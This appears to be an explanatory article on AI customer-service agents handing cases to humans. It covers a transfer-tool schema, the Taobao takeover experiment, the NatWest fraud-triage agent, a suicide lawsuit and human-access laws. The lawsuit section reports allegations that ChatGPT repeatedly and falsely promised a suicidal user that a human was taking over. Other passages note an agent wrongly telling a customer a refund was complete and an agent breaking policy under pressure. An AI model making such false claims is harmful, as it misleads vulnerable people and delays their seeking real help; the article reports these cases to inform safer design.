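  "description": "Hand this case to staff and stop working on it.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "reason": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["insufficient_evidence", "policy_conflict",
                 "authority_boundary", "customer_asked"]
      },
      "summary": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "What the customer wants and what they have told you"
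      },
      "status": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "What is finished, what failed and what is still open"
      },
      "next_step": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "A suggestion for staff, not a decision"
      },
      "blockers": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "What prevents you from resolving the case"
      }
    },
    "required": ["reason", "summary", "status", "next_step", "blockers"],
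    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

The model fills in only what requires understanding the conversation. The program should add the customer's number, the original request and the list of writes that the banking transfer in *AgentChangeBench* lacked. It should also block the agent's write tools for that case.

The fixed list of reasons lets the shop find transfers that help nobody. In an airline example from *XYEval* (2026), a customer demanded compensation for a completed flight and insisted on a supervisor. The agent gave in and made an unhelpful transfer, although it was aware of the policy. If many transfers list "customer_asked" and staff then give the same answer as the agent, the shop can decide whether the goodwill from these transfers is worth the staff time. Because the model supplies the reasons, somebody should check a sample of them against the conversations.

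Giving the human more information also increases the risk of exposing private data. Shivam reports in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* that Meta tested a feature that let its agent, Muse, pass phone calls to human contractors. The contractors completed 95–98% of calls in tests, more than the agent did alone, but some employees worried that a bug could expose private information to the contractors. The program can reduce this risk by sending each recipient only the fields they need. A contractor who only has to book a delivery needs the address and preferred time, but not the customer's payment details or the rest of the conversation.

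## Alibaba: a field experiment on what human takeover repairs

A well-written transfer helps only if the person who receives it can still fix the problem. In August 2024, Alibaba tested whether workers could do this when they took over chats with real customers from an AI agent on Taobao, its online marketplace. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, published in May 2026, reports the results.

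### How the experiment worked

The experiment covered 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise the agent, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. No workers had the agent in the first two weeks of August, and the test ran from 15 to 31 August. The researchers compared how each group's results changed between the two periods, so lasting differences between workers don't distort the estimates.

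The agent took only standard cases, which made up 5.8% of the chats. It used a language model to work out the problem, ask follow-up questions and apply a solution from Alibaba's written procedures. Supervisors kept all their other chats, and workers in the study typically had about three conversations open at once.

A takeover could start in two ways:

- A monitoring algorithm raised an alarm, either because the request had moved beyond what the agent could handle (a technical takeover) or because the customer showed frustration or doubt (an emotional takeover).
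- The supervisor, who could watch the chat on a separate screen, stepped in before any alarm.

The worker then finished the chat. Because the agent did not call a transfer tool itself, the experiment shows what a takeover achieves when it doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. It can't show whether the agent would have recognized that it needed help, or what it would have told the worker. The experiment measured only speed, customer ratings and repeat contacts, so a chat in which the agent gave a refund that the rules forbade would probably have counted as a success.

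### Faster chats and lower ratings

The table shows the effect of giving a worker the agent.

| | Chat duration | Customer rating (1 to 5) | Repeat contacts within seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chats | 16.8% shorter | 0.412 points lower | No clear change |
| The worker's other chats | 1.8% shorter | 0.091 points higher | No clear change |
| All chats | 3.2% shorter | No clear change | No clear change |

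The finding of "no clear change" in the standard chats doesn't rule out harm. The best estimate was that repeat contacts rose by 2.3 percentage points, with a plausible range from a small fall to a 5-point rise. When the researchers analysed the data by hour instead of by day, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points.

The workers' other chats improved even though the agent had no part in them. Supervisors switched away from these chats slightly less often and spent about six seconds less on other things during each one. The researchers conclude that the agent freed some of the supervisors' attention. Pay may also have contributed. The paper describes a quality bonus for the other chats but only payment by volume for the standard ones, which would give workers a reason to focus on the other chats.

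Overall ratings held steady largely because the agent handled so few cases. If the loss on standard chats and the gain on the others stayed the same size, the loss would outweigh the gain once standard chats exceeded about 18% of the total. A company that tries an agent on a small part of its traffic could therefore see no drop in its average rating until it expands the agent's use.

### Which takeovers preserved quality

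To see where the ratings fell, the researchers sorted 11,069 supervised chats by what happened in them. They matched each with a similar standard chat that a worker in the other group had handled alone.

| What happened | Share of supervised chats | Duration, as published | Duration, converted | Customer rating | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical takeover | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | 21% longer | No clear difference | No clear difference |
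| Emotional takeover | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 50% longer | 0.928 points lower | 6.0 points more |
| Takeover started by the worker | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 10% longer | 0.524 points lower | 3.2 points fewer (weak evidence) |
| No takeover | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | 48% shorter | 0.858 points lower | No clear difference |

The table has two duration columns because the researchers analysed the logarithm of duration and read the coefficients as percentages, which is nearly right for small effects but not for large ones. A coefficient of −0.646 means that the average chat took e^−0.646, or about 52%, of the usual time, so it was about 48% shorter rather than 65%.

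After a technical takeover, customers were about as satisfied as if a person had helped them from the start, and no more likely to come back. But they spent extra time on the agent's failed attempt. If a company can predict that a case will need a technical takeover, it should send the case straight to a person.

Chats without a takeover were about half as long, and customers did not come back more often, but they rated these chats much lower. The researchers suggest that customers disliked the way the agent communicated. Weighted by their share of all supervised chats, chats without a takeover account for roughly two-thirds of the total loss in ratings, and emotional takeovers account for about a fifth. Most of the loss would therefore have remained even if workers had fully satisfied every angry customer.

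Ratings after worker-started takeovers fell between those for the two kinds of alarm. The gap of 0.4 points between worker-started and emotional takeovers could be due to chance, because few customers leave a rating. The difference in repeat contacts is too large to be explained by chance. However, workers chose which chats to enter, and they may have picked ones they knew they could solve.

### Why workers did worse with angry customers

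The researchers give two linked reasons why emotional takeovers had poor results. The alarm came only after the customer's frustration had built up, and workers then put in less effort because they expected to fail, a response psychologists call learned helplessness. Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, gives the same explanation in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, and adds that a rescue "may not be effective at all" when a customer feels strongly negative.

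The evidence on effort comes from what workers did after taking over. A language model labelled the content of their messages, and its labels closely matched those of human reviewers.

| After the takeover | Technical | Started by the worker | Emotional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the worker | 10.0 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| Average delay before a reply | 20.0 seconds | 18.7 seconds | 21.0 seconds |
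| Chats in which the worker took the initiative | 58% | 57% | 44% |
| Empathy (1 to 3) | 1.73 | 1.69 | 1.71 |
| Worker's share of all exchanges | 65% | 60% | 43% |

Workers sent angry customers about one fewer message, took the initiative less often, asked fewer useful questions and offered weaker solutions, but they showed as much empathy. These differences fit the explanation, though most are modest and the delay was hardly longer than after a technical takeover.

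The last row supports the claim about lateness but is weak evidence about effort. Workers had about five exchanges with the customer after every kind of takeover. Their share of the exchanges was lower in emotional takeovers mainly because the agent had already had about seven, compared with three or four in the other kinds.

Fewer messages could also have other causes, such as an angry customer leaving early or a worker having nothing to offer because the rules forbid what the customer wants. The researchers did not ask workers what they expected, so learned helplessness remains a plausible guess about their motives.

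### What the matching can't settle

Alibaba randomly assigned workers but not takeovers. The researchers matched chats on information available at the start, such as the type of problem, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, the customer's history and the worker's past results. By definition, a chat with an emotional takeover went badly after that point, but the chat it was matched with only had to begin the same way.

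Some of these customers would have become angry with a person too, for example if they were not entitled to a refund. The loss of 0.928 points therefore includes both the damage done by the agent and the effect of bad news that anybody would have had to deliver, so it doesn't measure how much damage workers failed to repair.

The bias is in the opposite direction for chats without a takeover. These chats went smoothly enough to raise no alarm, so customers should have rated them better than the average matched chat. Customers rated them worse, so the agent's real negative effect on these customers may exceed 0.858 points.

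The researchers could reduce the problem by running the same alarm on chats handled entirely by people and matching supervised chats with the human-only chats that set it off. Alibaba could also vary the alarm's sensitivity at random to test directly whether earlier takeovers help.

A debt-collection experiment avoids the problem because people took over on a fixed day, regardless of how the earlier calls had gone. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Chinese consumer lender randomly assigned some late borrowers to an AI caller for the first five days and others to human callers throughout. From day 6, human callers handled both groups. The table shows how far the AI group's repayments lagged behind the human group's, as a share of the amount overdue.

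| Days late | Gap in repayments |
|---|---|
| 5, just before the takeover | 12 percentage points |
| 10 | 2 points |
| 30 | 0.8 points |
| 365 | Almost unchanged from day 30 |

Human callers repaired most of the damage within days but never all of it. Borrowers who had first spoken to the AI were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to miss each of the next twelve monthly payments. The effect of a poor start with a human caller, such as a beginner, wore off within a few days, so lost time alone doesn't seem to explain the lasting gap. The AI was an older speech system that the lender upgraded during 2021, and pressing people to pay is a different job from solving their problems. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a takeover can come too late to repair all the damage, even when the cases handed over weren't selected for being difficult.

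### When to start a takeover

Frustration is a late signal, because something usually has to go wrong before a customer shows it. In one example chat in the Alibaba paper, a customer paid 653 for a product but was refunded only 598. The agent replies that the refund has gone through and that there is no issue. A worker takes over, finds that the refund left out a service fee, and returns the rest.

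None of this customer's messages scored above 2 on a five-point scale of negative feeling, so an alarm set for strong frustration would have missed the case. Code could have caught it by comparing the two amounts. Code could also count how often a customer repeats an unanswered question, which takes little compute and can work before the customer gets angry.

A more sensitive alarm would alert workers earlier, but it would also interrupt some chats that the agent was about to resolve, and workers already took over 65% of the supervised chats. The cost rule from *Act or Escalate?* covers this tradeoff, except that the cost of waiting rises as the customer loses patience.

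A company can also let the customer decide. California will require this of large businesses from 1 January 2027 under AB 1609. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation End of Session Check In*, a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue must let website customers request a human agent during business hours, then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or book an appointment within one business day. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) puts the fine at up to $5,000 per violation.

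Such a request works even if the agent and the alarm both miss the problem. It would conflict with τ-bench's policy, which allows a transfer only when the agent can't handle the task. It also helps only customers who know they need a person, and a customer who was wrongly told that a refund is complete may leave without asking for one.

#### Stepping in before the customer sees a mistake

A person can also check an uncertain step before it reaches the customer. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at T-Tech. One model proposes the next step in a support case. If the step affects the customer, as sending a message or ending the chat does, a second model estimates whether a human operator would accept it. The program gives the step to an operator if confidence is below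 a set level, then continues from the result. The operator takes over the whole case only when necessary and can supervise several cases at once.

In a controlled test with about 15,000 customers per group, the system cut operators' active time per customer by 39%, from 227 seconds without it to 139 with it. It completed 45% of sessions without an operator. Reviewers who didn't know which method had handled a case found no clear difference in quality. However, they judged whether the case was resolved correctly, and Taobao's customers gave low ratings even to chats that seemed to resolve their problem.

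While the system was still learning, operators approved its critical steps by hand. They accepted 91.7% of the chat transfers it proposed but only 50.8% of the messages. The high acceptance rate for transfers suggests that the system rarely proposed one without good reason, but it doesn't measure how often the system failed to propose one when it should have.

### Who takes over

The Taobao workers both supervised the agent and handled their own chats. The researchers compare this mixed role with a specialist team that would only supervise, an arrangement Alibaba did not test.

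| | Specialist supervisors | Mixed roles |
|---|---|---|
| Likely advantage | They can watch more closely and step in sooner | They stay familiar with customers' problems, and their other chats may improve |
| Likely disadvantage | They lose practice in ordinary cases and deal with frustrated customers all day | Their own chats distract them, so they may step in late |

Only the improvement in other chats is a finding from the experiment, and the other points are arguments. Lu doubts that many people would want to face angry customers all the time, and recommends extra training, incentives and recognition for anyone who does. Pay matters in a mixed role too, because a worker who earns the same for a quick takeover as for a careful one isn't rewarded for the extra effort the company wants.

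Someone also has to be free when the alarm sounds. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the average wait in a queue, which in simplified form is

wait = *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²) / 2 × *s*

Here *ρ* is the share of time that staff are busy, *s* is the average time a case takes, and *c*² measures how much that time varies between cases. If a takeover lasts eight minutes on average and *c*² is 1, the wait is 8 minutes when staff are busy half the time, 32 minutes at 80% and 72 minutes at 90%. The formula treats the team as a single worker. A team of several people would have shorter waits, but they would also rise steeply as the team approached full capacity.

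An agent changes both sides of this calculation by reducing the number of cases that reach staff and leaving them with harder ones that vary more in length. If *c*² rose from 1 to 3, the wait would double even if staff were no busier. Choi and colleagues found that after one improvement, the AI caller collected 3 percentage points more by day 5, and the people who took over on day 6 collected 3 points less because the remaining cases were harder. A company that judged those people by their old targets would wrongly conclude that they had become worse at their job.

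Bartolucci and Vivo also show that busy reviewers have good reason to check less, because each check keeps other cases waiting. A supervisor with too many chats would presumably also start fewer takeovers early, leaving more customers to wait for the alarm. The effect may be worse than such models predict. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which models when an AI system should escalate, assumes human service is always perfect and lists fatigue under a growing backlog as future work.

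A company should therefore staff takeovers for its busiest hours and keep some people free, even if that looks wasteful on quiet days. Otherwise, when the alarm goes off, a frustrated customer only moves from the agent to a queue. For someone in danger, that wait could have far worse consequences than a bad rating.

### Evidence from newer agents

The Taobao agent dates from May 2024, and language models have improved greatly since then, so its low ratings and its need for help in 65% of chats are poor guides to how a current agent would perform. People's ability to calm an angry customer has presumably changed much less.

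*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) describes a newer agent at T-Tech that answers questions about a referral programme. At each turn, the agent chooses whether to answer, ask a question, hand the case to a person or end the exchange. In an eight-day randomized test, it replaced a scripted bot for some customers.

| | Scripted bot | New agent |
|---|---|---|
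| Conversations closed without a person | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Customers who made contact again within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Reviewed conversations with at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |

The fall in repeat contacts matters because an agent could close more conversations by failing to transfer customers who needed a person. If it had done so, more of those customers would probably have come back. Operators also spent 30.4% less time per customer.

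This comparison is less demanding than Taobao's, which compared the agent with people. The new agent also has only read tools, and requests that need more authority go to a person. If it wrongly keeps a case instead of transferring it, the customer may get a bad answer, but the agent can't change a record. Stoianov and colleagues note that their results don't show that agents with wider powers are reliable.

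*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, 2026) reports on five uses of AI agents, including card delivery and debt management, at Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million users. In most of them, customer satisfaction was within a few percentage points of that for expert human agents. Taobao's ratings suggest a much larger gap, though the tasks and measures differ.

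A better agent can also make the opposite mistake of transferring customers it could have helped. In *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a language model reviewed the records of a card-management agent built on GPT-5.2 and marked unnecessary transfers. An agent that never transferred anyone would pass this check, so the developers also measured customer satisfaction after release.

None of these newer studies separates takeover results by what caused the takeover, so they don't show whether people have become better at rescuing a customer whom an AI agent has already made angry.

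## People in distress: when a transfer to a human has to work

A slow or failed transfer matters most to someone who has just found money missing from their account or is thinking about suicide. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that the British bank NatWest built for customers who report fraud, scams or disputed payments.

### How NatWest's agent sorts and hands over cases

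The agent asks the customer questions to fill gaps in their story and summarizes the key facts. It then classifies the case as fraud, a scam, a dispute or inconclusive, so that it goes to the right specialist team. In banking, a case is usually called fraud if somebody else made the payment, a scam if a criminal tricked the customer into making it, and a dispute if a seller didn't deliver what the customer paid for. A message such as "I've lost £800" could describe any of the three, so the agent has to ask who made the payment and why.

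The bank used commercial language models without further training. It gave them its policy as written instructions covering the agent's role, its behavior, the order of its questions and what it must not do. Because the agent only sorts cases, its typical mistake is to send a customer to the wrong team.

A second model monitors the automated chat for signs that it should stop, for example because the customer wants to end it or shows signs of vulnerability. It then directs the customer to a better route, such as a direct phone line to a specialist team. The handover therefore doesn't depend on the model that generates the questions, but it still depends on the second model detecting these situations and on the customer making the call.

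Other filters block abusive or manipulative messages and any message that isn't in English. A frightened customer may fall back on their first language, so a message blocked for not being in English should also lead to the phone line.

### How the bank tested it

| Test | Who played the customer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 3,000 cases based on past calls | A language model | Classification 20.0% to 30.6% better than the old phone menu, depending on the agent's model |
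| Three rounds of trials by specialists | The bank's own experts | Classification 16.0% better on average |
| Handovers | Prepared trigger phrases | Precision and recall above 90% |

In the first test, a language model received the transcript of a real call, with details of the customer and the transactions, and then played that customer in a chat. GPT-5 achieved the 30.6% gain in preliminary testing. Atreya and colleagues report gains relative to the old phone menu but not the menu's accuracy. If the menu had sorted 60% of cases correctly, for example, a relative gain of 30.6% would raise that to about 78%.

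The gain was roughly half as large when experts played the customers. A simulated customer works from a transcript that already contains the facts, so it may explain the problem more clearly than someone in a panic. Atreya and colleagues describe the agent as deployed, but all the results they report come from tests.

They also had GPT-4.1 grade conversations by answering yes-or-no questions. It agreed with the experts 79% to 92% of the time on matters such as factual accuracy, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration, where random answers would agree half the time. The researchers accept that people may need to check emotionally delicate cases.

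### Unneeded and missed transfers

Precision, the share of transfers that were needed, falls when the agent makes unneeded ones. Recall, the share of needed transfers that the agent made, falls when it misses some. The table uses invented numbers to show how the same agent could score in a test and in a live service where few customers need a person.

| | Test with 200 chats | Live service with 10,000 chats |
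|---|---|---|
| Chats that need a person | 100 | 100 |
| Needed transfers made | 90 | 90 |
| Missed transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Unneeded transfers | 10 | 990 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 90% | 8% |

In both columns, the agent transfers 10% of the customers who don't need a person. The live service has 9,900 such customers, compared with 100 in the other column, so most of its transfers are unneeded. Atreya and colleagues don't report what share of their test phrases needed a handover, so readers can't use their precision figure to predict how many unneeded calls the specialist team would get.

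A precision of 8%, or 12 transfers for every customer who needed one, might still be acceptable. At $10 of staff time per transfer, that is $120. Under the cost rule from *Act or Escalate?*, if a missed crisis is 1,000 times as bad as a transfer, the agent should transfer the customer whenever it is less than 99.9% sure that it can cope alone. But the team would then receive 1,080 customers instead of 100, and without more staff the people in real trouble would wait behind the others.

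The 10 missed customers are the greater worry, and the recall figure covers only the kinds of situation the testers thought to include. Both measures also cover only the agent's decision to hand over, not whether anybody answered the phone.

### An alleged takeover with no human behind it

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old graduate in Texas, died by suicide in July 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that November. They allege, among other things, that ChatGPT told him a human was taking over the conversation when no such transfer existed.

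According to Lanier Law Firm's *Amended Complaint* (2026), this first happened about three weeks before his death. ChatGPT wrote, "i'm letting a human take over from here", and described that human as someone trained to support him. When he asked whether it could really do that, it replied that it couldn't and that the message appeared automatically. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT contacted nobody, that it promised him a human five more times on the night he died, and that only one of those five messages mentioned 988, the US crisis line.

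CNN reviewed nearly 70 pages of chats from his last hours and excerpts from thousands more. *‘You’re not rushing. You’re just ready’* (Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera) describes messages promising a human on both occasions, but attributes the claim that ChatGPT had no such feature to the lawsuit. The evidence that the messages appeared is therefore strong, but the lack of a transfer feature remains an allegation. ChatGPT's reply supports that allegation only weakly, because models often explain their behaviour wrongly.

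OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and told CNN it was reviewing the court filings. It added that an October 2025 update had made ChatGPT better at recognizing distress, calming conversations and guiding people towards real-world support. The statement CNN quoted did not address the promise of a transfer to a human.

Tech Justice Law, which helps represent the family, says in *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* that the case is part of a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco Superior Court, which has combined similar suits since 3 February 2026. Tech Justice Law lists no verdict.

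Falsely promising someone in distress a transfer to a human can do more harm than promising nothing. If they believe a trained person is about to arrive, they have a reason to wait instead of calling a crisis line. When no one comes, they have little reason to believe the next promise.

This mistake is easy to make, because a model can write that a human is coming without calling any tool. It can also happen when the agent does call a tool. The transfer tool in τ-bench is only a placeholder, and if a developer left a similar one in a real product, the agent would tell the customer that the transfer had succeeded, but no human would come.

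### What OpenAI has built since

In May 2026 OpenAI began to offer adult users a way to involve somebody they know. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes these steps:

1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If an automated system detects a possible serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with them and suggests how to begin.
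3. A small team of trained people reviews the situation, and aims to do so in under an hour.
4. If they see a serious concern, the contact gets a short message with the general reason and a request to check in, without any of the conversation.

This is an alert rather than a transfer, because nobody takes over the chat. The wording in step 2 is sound because it describes what may happen without guaranteeing it. The review should prevent many needless alarms, but an hour is too long for people in immediate danger. ChatGPT still points them to crisis lines and emergency services, and OpenAI states that the feature doesn't replace either.

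The feature also helps only people who have someone to name and who set it up beforehand, so it may exclude some of the most isolated users. Parents can receive similar alerts about a teenager's linked account.

The Shamblins want stronger measures and have asked the court to make OpenAI report suicidal statements to emergency contacts and automatically end any conversation about suicide or self-harm. Ending the conversation would stop a chatbot from encouraging a suicidal person, as they allege happened. It could also leave that person alone at the worst moment, so the program should first put them in touch with someone else or at least show them how to reach help.

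### Announcing a transfer only after it succeeds

To avoid making a false promise, the agent should base its announcement on the transfer tool's result. The tool should report success only when a person has accepted the case, as CHAP's handoff requires. The table shows one way a company could design this.

| The tool returns | The program tells the user | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The name of the person who has joined | That person takes over and the agent stops |
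| Waiting | That nobody has joined yet, the expected wait, and a number to call now | The agent keeps talking and the program keeps trying |
| Unavailable | That it can't connect them to a person here, and who can help instead | The agent stays in the chat and the program alerts a manager |

The program should write these messages itself, because the model might turn "waiting" into "someone is on the way". The program should also treat an error or a missing reply as "unavailable". If a worker accepts the case and then writes nothing for a minute, the status should go back to "waiting".

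The model can still write in its own words that a human is coming, so the program needs to check outgoing messages for this claim and hold any that contain it unless the status is "accepted". As with checks for a customer's consent, a second model would do this better than a keyword search, but not perfectly.

The fallback has to work when none of the company's staff are on duty. For a person at risk of suicide, the fallback is a crisis line or the emergency services, and the agent should show the number at the first sign of danger, before it tries to reach staff. For a fraud victim, the bank could let the agent freeze the card at once, which protects the money whether or not anybody answers and is easy for staff to reverse. Developers should also test the tool with no staff logged in, because a test during office hours won't show what happens overnight.

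### Legal rights to a human

Some laws now require companies to have a person available. Spain's customer-service law (BOE, *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre*, 2025) forbids companies from relying on answering machines or chatbots alone. Customers can ask for a person from the main menu or at any point in a conversation with a bot. That person must reply in real time and identify themselves.

The law covers basic services such as water, energy, transport and post. It also covers any company that sells to consumers and has at least 250 employees, more than €50 million in annual revenue or a balance sheet above €43 million. According to El Cronista's *Por disposición de la Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención*, companies have until 28 December 2026 to comply.

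Companies must answer 95% of requests for a person in under three minutes on average, but Infobae's *Ya es oficial* (2026) points out that this doesn't guarantee three minutes for every call. Suppose 100 customers ask for a person. If 60 wait one minute and 35 wait six, those 95 wait about 2.8 minutes on average. The company has met the target, although 35 customers waited six minutes and the other five may have waited much longer.

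The law also prohibits companies from cutting off customers because the wait is long. A dissatisfied customer can ask for a supervisor, and if none is free within three minutes, the company may call back on the same working day. Older and disabled people get priority on the phone.

Several kinds of company have different rules:

| Company | Access to a person | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and other financial firms | Required if they offer service by phone or online | For calls, as soon as their staff and equipment allow |
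| Telecoms | Bots may answer first, but a person must be available in the end | No figure in the telecoms law |
| Small cooperatives and non-profits that provide basic services | Adapted rules | For non-profits, the law waits until the government has written those rules |

The general law applies to banks and telecoms only where their own rules leave gaps, so lawyers may argue over how far its three-minute limit covers them. Someone reporting a stolen payment to a Spanish bank therefore has a weaker claim to a quick answer than someone asking about a water bill.

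EU law contains similar rights. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* reports that the directives on consumer credit and distance marketing give customers of financial services a right to human intervention when they deal with a chatbot. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a new regulation would extend this to payments by requiring that users have access to human customer support and not only chatbots. In *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, Sartor and Orban (2026) wrote that the final vote was still to come and that they expected companies to have to comply in the first half of 2028.

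California's AB 1609 will apply its 15-minute limit only during business hours. Spain also ties customer service to business hours, but it counts an online shop as open whenever customers can buy, so a shop that takes orders all night must have people available all night. Providers of continuous basic services must take outage reports around the clock.

These laws concern customers with a question or complaint about a purchase or service. They don't require a general chatbot to find a counsellor for a user who mentions suicide.

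### What a guaranteed human costs

Telecinco's *Atender llamadas en menos de tres minutos y prohibir contestadores automáticos* (2026) reports that many Spanish companies called the cost unaffordable. The industry association DigitalES compared the three-minute rule to the standard for 112, the emergency number, and argued that thousands of companies would need oversized call centres.

The strength of this objection depends on the size of the team. Suppose each case takes eight minutes on average and customers arrive at random. Under the queue formula that Bartolucci and Vivo use, one person working alone can be busy only about 27% of the time if the average wait must stay below three minutes. Under the standard formula for teams, ten people sharing one queue can be busy about 85% of the time. A large call centre at midday can therefore meet the target with little idle time, but a night shift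 of one or two people can't.

An average also counts every request equally, so a company can comply while a fraud victim waits behind twenty people with questions about their bills. An agent like NatWest's could identify urgent cases and move them to the front of the queue, while answering simple questions itself. Customers whose urgent cases it missed would still need the right to ask for a person.
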